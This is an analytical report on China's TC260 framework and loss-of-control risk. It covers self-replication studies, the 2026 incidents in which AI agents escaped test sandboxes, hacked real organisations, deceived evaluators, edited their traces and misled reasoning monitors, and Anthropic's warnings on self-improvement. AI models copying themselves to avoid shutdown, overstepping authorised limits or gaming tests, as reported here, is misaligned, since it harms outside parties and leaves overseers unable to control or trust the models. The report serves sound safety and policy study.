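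A simpler explanation is that the drafters may have wanted to allow for a bigger surprise after a year in which AI advanced faster than they expected. According to Jiang, the preface to version 2.0 called the past year's breakthroughs "beyond expectation", the same words that Jiang's translation uses for the leaps. The breakthroughs included powerful reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small open models that made AI much easier to deploy.

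### What version 2.0 added around the sentence

TC260 moved the passage from the ethical problems of particular applications to the new class of derivative risks, where it fits better. That class also included falling demand for labour, the strain that computing centres put on electricity, land and water, and users' emotional dependence on humanlike AI products.

TC260 also added a fifth principle, *kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong* (可信应用、防范失控), or "trusted application, preventing loss of control". None of the four principles in version 1.0 had mentioned human control of AI. *Shikong* is a broad word, so it is unclear from the principle's name alone how serious a danger TC260 had in mind. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, thinks the principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival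 and development. The Straits Times cited an expert interpretation on the CAC's website that gave much the same reading and also referred to AI "breaking loose".

A new appendix set out the principles of trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer, China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that human control comes first on its list. TC260 calls for a human control system at critical stages, to "ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations" it suggests circuit breakers and one-click control. If an agent that trades shares suddenly began placing thousands of orders a minute, a circuit breaker could automatically halt its trading, and a supervisor could use one-click control to shut it down.

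These measures are much more concrete than the single line on emergencies in version 1.0. They should work well on a system that runs in a known place and does not resist. But they would not reach the copies in TC260's scenario, or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Version 2.0 discusses open models at length, but the risks Sheehan and Singer describe are defects that spread to other products and criminals who train "malicious models". They found TC260's remedy, stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open models, "unsatisfying".

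The other large addition was a method for grading risks. In version 1.0 TC260 had proposed grading AI systems, and in version 2.0 it set out how to grade the risks themselves. SESEC lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on what people use the AI for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A translation tool for tourists would presumably rank low on the first two factors even if it had millions of users, while a highly autonomous system that controls a city's water supply would rank high on at least two.

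Grading by intelligence lets regulators account for the leap scenario, but the other factors could lower a model's grade. A powerful new model that is still in its developer's laboratory has few users and no sensitive application, so only its intelligence would raise its grade. A leap could well appear at this stage. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

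### How observers read the change

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In a commentary on the CAC's website, which Jiang summarises, Wang argued that the core objective had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, and that the newly added risks went well beyond familiar topics such as harmful content.

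Wang is right that human control became much more prominent. It went from an instruction to users in key sectors, on the second-last page of the 2024 guidelines, to one of five principles for everyone in 2025. But the concern was not new. Hong makes a similar overstatement in an expert explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote. The explainer credits version 2.0 with bringing existential risks "into policy considerations" and gives weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples, but version 1.0 had covered both. In 2025, TC260 mostly ranked the danger higher and added more detailed ways of responding to it.

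Sheehan and Singer also regard the discussion of catastrophic risks as one of the main changes, but they are more cautious about its effects. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and they ask which of these the Communist Party prioritizes. Control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. They describe the attention to loss of control as an attempt to anticipate large-scale risks that may be emerging.

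Sheehan and Singer also considered whether TC260 had written the document mainly for foreigners, in which case the passages on loss of control might be little more than diplomacy. Both versions came with an official English translation, and TC260 linked version 1.0 to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal from 2023. But the release took place during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week, and China presented a different AI initiative there. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 had also drafted a plan of the domestic standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the autumn of 2025. They conclude that the main audience was domestic. The evidence supports this for the framework as a whole, but it is weaker for the passages on loss of control,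 because the standards they mention cover labelling rather than that risk.

### Official concern or expert opinion?

Accounts of who wrote version 2.0 differ in emphasis. The official announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, calls it a "technical document" and says that China's national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) drafted it with AI institutions, research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the CAC. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributes the drafting to "the Chinese government", working with much the same partners. Sheehan and Singer found leading universities and companies in the acknowledgements, including Alibaba and Huawei. They treat the text as evidence of how China's technical experts and policy advisers think, and of how the party-state studies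 a technology before settling on a policy.

Expert and official views are hard to separate here. CNCERT and TC260 both come under the CAC, according to Sheehan and Singer, and the CAC probably did not object to the warning about AI competing with humanity for control, since it appeared in two successive versions. The CAC also published Wang's commentary, which refers to the survival of humanity, on its own website. Zheng's briefing shows that at least one scientist who worried about the problem had access to the top leadership, although Concordia AI's summary does not say whether Zheng raised it with the Politburo.

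Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, from early 2025, reports that national plans for technical AI standards also mentioned frontier safety risks, meaning risks from the most advanced models. High-level plans for public safety and emergencies referred to AI safety too. But "AI safety" is a broad term, and a government can include it in an emergency plan because of deepfakes or power grid failures.

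The standards are a better test, because they show what TC260 specifically asked for. In a talk published as *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng pointed out that a draft standard from May 2024 had not specified long-term risks. Ng thought that version 1.0 gave some indication of how standards bodies were thinking, but that it was not yet clear whether the same concerns would reach the final standards. On 22 September 2025, one week after version 2.0, TC260 released guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. These were an obvious place for such concerns, because emergency management was the only technical countermeasure that TC260 had matched with uncontrollable AI in 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the guidelines set out how to classify, grade and respond to security incidents, but did not explicitly address frontier risks.

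Not all Chinese experts shared the drafters' concern. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. But it ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. This is compatible with the framework's wording, since someone can believe that an event "cannot be ruled out" and still prefer to deal with fraud and data leaks first.

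The evidence up to the end of 2025 suggests that technical advisers took the danger seriously and that the regulator was willing to publish their view, but that officials had not yet made it a priority. The clearest sign of concern among the top leadership came on 17 July 2026, when President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua quotes Xi as saying that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly measures for *fangfan shikong*, "preventing loss of control", must improve. TC260 had used the same words in its principle ten months earlier. Xi also spoke of inherent and derivative risks, the names of two of the framework's risk classes. The shared vocabulary suggests that the experts' language and the leadership's had converged by then, but it does not show which had influenced the other.

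## Experiments and incidents, 2024 to 2026

Three months after TC260 warned in version 1.0 that AI might copy itself, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had done so when asked, on a machine the researchers had prepared. Other teams have since tested models with less help, and the best model in the newest tests still succeeds in most attempts. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that agents under test had got into the computers of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

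### What the Fudan researchers tested

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested whether two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama3.1-70B, could replicate themselves. They gave each model software for running commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on the same device and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model, which ended the attempt.

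A few months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Each model had ten trials and now had to install its copy in a separate virtual machine. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best two did so in 70 per cent of trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in 30 per cent. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to replicate more often.

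These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on parts of the same task and found that the models could complete few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues argued that the companies had not brought out their models' full abilities and had published too little about their methods for others to check. The researchers' own software made the model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked.

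But Pan and colleagues at Fudan had made parts of the task easy. The prompt contained the login details for the new machine, the project folder contained scripts for starting the model, and a suitable processor was available. The agent did not have to find a computer, pay for it or get past anyone who objected. The researchers tested the copying step, which falls in the middle of what METR calls rogue replication, and supplied most of what comes before it.

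The task still required more than copying a folder. The agents had no step-by-step instructions, and they had to notice that the researchers had deliberately left some necessary programs off the list of requirements. They also had to copy themselves in full, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind had asked models to install a different, smaller model, so the two sides were measuring somewhat different things. Whether the 2024 models crossed a "red line" depends on whether the line forbids copying even with the owner's help, or only copying that the owner is trying to prevent.

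### From separate skills to a full chain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divided the problem into smaller skills. Its RepliBench benchmark of 2025 has separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting model files out, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time meets it if the attempts are independent. It makes some sense for a danger in which one success could be enough, but meeting it is only weak evidence that a model is reliable.

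AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on the institute's self-replication evaluations rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The evaluations used simplified tasks, and an agent that does well on each task may still fail to complete them in sequence.

Air and colleagues, working with Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told an agent to break into another computer and install a working model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. Their published success rates exclude refusals, but the last column of the table counts refusals as failures.

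| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
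| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic's models improved from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves, because their own files stay on their developers' servers. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Claude can break into a vulnerable machine and set up a model there, not how easily it could escape from Anthropic.

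The Qwen models copied themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It installed a copy of itself in the United States, that copy installed another in Finland, and the Finnish copy installed one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

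The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple weakness, no further defences and an expensive processor available to run the copy. An agent on the open internet would have to find such machines, and would lose them if their owners noticed. Refusals offer less protection than the table suggests, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to refuse less.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) let language models produce offspring by training new models as well as by copying files. Small models could replicate and evolve, with selection improving later generations. Hintze found that large models cannot yet train their own successors this way because of technical and economic limits.

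While these abilities grew, two developers reduced the role of replication in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from the capability thresholds for one of its safeguard levels, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category where it no longer delays a release.

### Copying without an instruction

The agents in these tests were following instructions. The Fudan studies provide less evidence than their summaries suggest about whether a model would copy itself unasked. In the 2024 study, Pan and colleagues tested a scenario in which a bad actor adds code to an AI system. When someone tried to shut the system down, the code instructed it to replicate first. The system did so, and a copy survived. A criminal could use this method to make an AI system harder to remove, but in this scenario the bad actor, not the model, supplied the goal of keeping the system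 running.

In a more worrying case from the 2025 study, a system working on an unrelated task detected that people meant to shut it down and copied itself to another machine, although nobody had explicitly told it to. This is close to what Omohundro predicted for the chess robot. It is much less clear how often this would happen outside a scenario built to invite it. In another scenario from the same study, the researchers told the system to avoid termination.

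*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a more natural setting. Researchers gave agents ordinary maintenance work on a server cluster, such as balancing the load or keeping a service running, and recorded whether they started copies of themselves. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. They also cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, in which advanced models sometimes tried to copy their files to outside servers after learning that their developers would replace them.

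AISI's trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, found no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate "spontaneously". That word matters because an agent that starts more copies of a program when a website is overloaded may only be doing its job, as an engineer would. Copying becomes a loss-of-control problem if the agent makes copies that nobody authorised, or keeps them running after the overload has passed.

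Researchers at Tsinghua University and colleagues in Shanghai and Cambridge looked for such behaviour across longer tasks. *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet Jiqizhixin, describes 400 test cases in which a model failed only if it both reached a dangerous goal and got past a monitoring agent. In one case, a very small-scale example of resource acquisition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ran short of memory on a shared computer and ended other agents' programs to free some for itself.

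In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to prepare a training experiment. It chose the more dangerous data, copied model files and presented the unauthorised training as routine. One altered training run is far from recursive self-improvement. The main evidence on that danger comes from measurements of the pace of AI research, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, rather than from misbehaving agents.

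The Tsinghua researchers also tried to predict failures from shorter tests. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. The product had a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect) with the models' average failure rates in the long tasks. The correlation was 0.57 for individual pairs of model and scenario.

The combined scores lay between 0.06 and 0.17, which Jiqizhixin calls relatively limited. But because the three factors are multiplied, the combined score can be low even when each factor is moderate. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a model that scores 0.55 on all three gets only 0.17.

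### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out of the test environment, went online and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, where they took the test's answers from a database. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had done this. Jiqizhixin points out that, for the test, OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

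According to CCTV News, the UN panel's later review added that the agents had opened communication between environments that should have been separate, deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. No person told them to do any of this. Hugging Face then investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. Cao credits GLM-5.2 with blocking the attack, but The Straits Times, reporting Hugging Face's account, mentions only its use in the analysis.

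A similar breach had occurred that June, when another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics without authorisation and opened files that were not public. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic traced all four to cybersecurity exercises from one outside partner. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious.

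In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 acquired resources for the sake of an exercise. It needed a phone number to open an account, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found another way to register and published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

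Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped as soon as it identified them as real. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the record.

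In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to think it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in its later assessment. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more readily acknowledged that people might be harmed, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

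Cao reports that Meta also disclosed that one of its models had changed the internal operating environment of a company's system during an evaluation. Cao quotes Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, who said the real problem in OpenAI's case was the company's failure to control its test, and that warnings about the model's hacking skills also served as advertising for it. Poor isolation explains how the agents reached outside systems, but not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognised as real.

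### The British institute's 122 runs

AISI also had an incident, and its report includes a count of the runs that went wrong, which the companies' disclosures mostly lack. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran two cybersecurity challenges 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task, and AISI counted 19 such actions. According to Forkast, the institute was testing seven models. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

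Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such cases in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. The figure for all 122 runs, about 8 per cent, obscures a large difference between models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the safeguards that come with Anthropic's public models were off, so the 21 per cent is not an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves for ordinary customers.

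In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Forkast reports that when others began to question the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute as calling the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs in real time, and by 1 October it could resume most of its work.

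According to The Straits Times, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed an AISI testing sandbox in August. A sandbox is an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The case matters for the Chinese debate because it makes overstepping harder to treat as a fault of American companies alone. It is weaker evidence than the AISI incident in July, though, because bypassing a sandbox does not by itself mean attacking anyone outside it.

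### When a model suspects a test

After these incidents, developers and AISI tested newer models in simulations of them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in one such test, against roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate looks like progress, but in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful in the real world, or they might mistake it for a simulation and cause harm there too.

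Anthropic and AISI explain the improvement differently, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often realise they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, good laboratory results may partly reflect the models' awareness of the test.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during its own audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the records, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic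 gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

Conversely, a model may wrongly claim to be in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the AISI incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks nothing is real.

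Such excuses can also mislead monitors. Anthropic reviewed the records of its incidents with new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning. The software missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch it. The problem may grow, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of unreleased models, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

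### Is there a lasting drive for power?

There is now strong evidence from several developers and a government institute that agents overstep limits to finish a task. Some of the cases involved real targets. Shao Pengming, the security scholar whom Cao interviewed, says the models in the 2026 cases broke through restrictions and looked for login details to complete an assigned task. AISI saw a simple example in a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems.

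An agent with a lasting drive for power might keep its stolen access after finishing the task, or work towards the same hidden aim in unrelated jobs. Anthropic looked for signs of this in its four incidents and found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Some of the models tried to stop the exercise. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation, and Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence was unmistakable. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had less reason to do either.

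Another AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Such sabotage would have been a much clearer sign than a stolen password that a model was working against the people who oversee it.

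One reason for caution about all of this is that Anthropic was judging its own models, although it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Another is that it had already misread the models' stated beliefs once. Its finding about oversight does not cover the AISI incident, in which the agent rewrote its traces, or OpenAI's agents, which worked together and deceived their evaluators. As far as anyone has shown, the concealment served the task in both cases, but hiding is useful for many other purposes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely", but lists as one limitation of that judgement that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

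Omohundro and Bostrom's argument does not require a machine that values power for itself, and Mythos 5 looked for money in order to solve an exercise. The absence of a drive therefore counts against them less than it might seem to. The incidents did not test their claim that such behaviour would become lasting in a more capable agent with a longer task. An agent running a business for a year would have reasons to keep money and accounts that an agent with a single exercise lacks. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

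## Anthropic's warnings and the Chinese reaction, June to December 2026

The warnings that came from Anthropic in 2026 were mainly about recursive self-improvement, which versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework do not mention. The people who gave the warnings did not all agree. Co-founder Jack Clark made a personal forecast in May that was bolder than the paper the company published in June. In September two researchers who had resigned spoke out, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Chinese officials and newspapers reacted mostly to Amodei, who had also urged Washington to keep advanced chips out of China.

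### The June paper on self-improvement

In early June, Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's internal research group, The Anthropic Institute, published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They trace how the company's work has changed. Until 2023, people wrote all the code. Chatbots then began to supply short pieces for engineers to copy, and from 2025 agents could edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, dated only "20XX", Claude would build and train its own successors. Clark and Favaro write that Anthropic has not reached that stage, and that it is not inevitable but could come before most institutions are ready.

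Some of their evidence is public. The length of the tasks that models can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with seven months before. The rest comes from inside Anthropic:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (spring 2026) | Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity |
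| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Another Claude model judged success |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | People set the goal and the checks |
| Claude's next research step better than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Covers only moments when the researcher went off course |

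The training program shows how much Claude has improved at tasks where someone else sets the goal. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program run four times faster.

The last row matters more for self-improvement, because Anthropic concedes that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing what to work on. The result is weaker than it looks, because the 129 moments in the sample were ones where researchers had chosen poorly, so their choices were easy to improve on. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that directed research would face both kinds of moment without knowing which was which.

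In another experiment, Claude agents ran almost a whole research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

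Clark and Favaro consider the objection that choosing the right problem is the part of research that counts. They answer that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

Clark and Favaro describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they think unlikely. AI could do most of the development work while people still set the direction, which is where they think the industry is heading. Or AI could take over development entirely and build its own successors. They think the risk of losing control is greatest in this third case. Today's models occasionally pursue something their developers did not intend. If such a model builds its successor, it could pass on the fault, and over several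 generations such faults could become more frequent and harder to understand. Capable models might instead solve the problem or stop development themselves, but Clark and Favaro worry that people may lack the tools to tell which is happening.

People can lose control in this way without any model escaping. Anthropic already has a mild version of the problem because its agents write code faster than people can review it.

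Anthropic did not announce a pause, but said it would be good for the world to have the option of one. It said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. CP24's *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* (2026) reports that Clark, speaking on CNN, compared the industry to a car with an accelerator and no brake, and cited the Cold War as proof that rivals can agree on limits.

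### Clark's 60 per cent

The best-known estimate in this debate is Clark's own, not a company forecast. In *Import AI 455*, a newsletter issue from 4 May, Clark (2026) gave a 60 per cent or higher chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also gives a figure of 30 per cent for 2027. Anthropic was more cautious that week. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the company claimed "early signs" in its new research agenda that AI was speeding up AI development.

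Clark relied on public benchmarks. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. Models did less well at training a small, unfinished model to perform better, a task closer to building a successor. The best scored 25 to 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for human researchers. Clark thinks AI research resembles building with Lego more than discovering general relativity, so a system without radical ideas could still automate most of it. He wrote in May, before most of the year's AI proofs in mathematics, that AI could not yet produce such ideas.

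The forecast is a personal judgement made without a formula. It covers only whether AI could do the work, not whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

Clark uses a simple calculation to show why control might fail. If a method for making models behave as intended is 99.9 per cent accurate, and each generation passes its errors on to the next, accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations (0.999^50) and about 61 per cent after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors. A developer who tested and repaired each model would interrupt the decline, as long as the tests found the faults. Tests may miss faults, however, because recent models often detect when they are being tested.

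### Resignations and a call to slow down

In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), an AFP report, quotes him as saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

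Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote three days later that humanity "may not survive this transition". ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Benton as saying that safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because less careful people would take their place if they stopped, but they may take part in enormous harm by continuing. Neither the June paper nor Amodei's essay gives a date for human extinction. Coxon's remark is evidence of what some insiders fear, but it does not describe how the catastrophe would happen.

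In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was the Hugging Face breach. He argued that a group of agents just as badly behaved but more capable could do catastrophic damage, and feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

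This second argument depends on agents becoming more capable without becoming better behaved. The breach alone cannot show that they will, because OpenAI had deliberately made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. But Amodei wants to slow down for the same reason, and would use the extra time to improve behaviour first. He thinks even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them.

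The plan has three steps. The first is for each leading company to give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and offered the evaluators desks, badges and laptops. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Such an agreement may need exemptions from US competition law. The third step is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

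OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown two days later, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins".

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing laws that would require them, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the most advanced development in general. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the June paper, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the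 option of a temporary pause. The positions are compatible only if he was rejecting a pause under present conditions, without the verification that Anthropic had demanded in June.

### Has AI research sped up?

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, and that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

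Readers cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The estimate also covers tasks with a clear goal, where Claude was strongest according to the June paper. Even if the pace has doubled, that does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Five days later Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which covers both observed and expected speed-ups. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing was more guarded than Amodei's September essay, which described a drastic acceleration already under way. Both can be true if the observed speed-up was large but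 would not have met the threshold without the expected gains.

Google DeepMind had come to a different conclusion about its own work in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), it found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind put down to more computing power and investment.

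DeepMind's finding shows that a company can let AI write most of its code without its models improving faster, so Anthropic's figures on code are weak evidence of acceleration on their own. The finding does not refute METR's, because the two studies measured different things and the companies may use AI differently.

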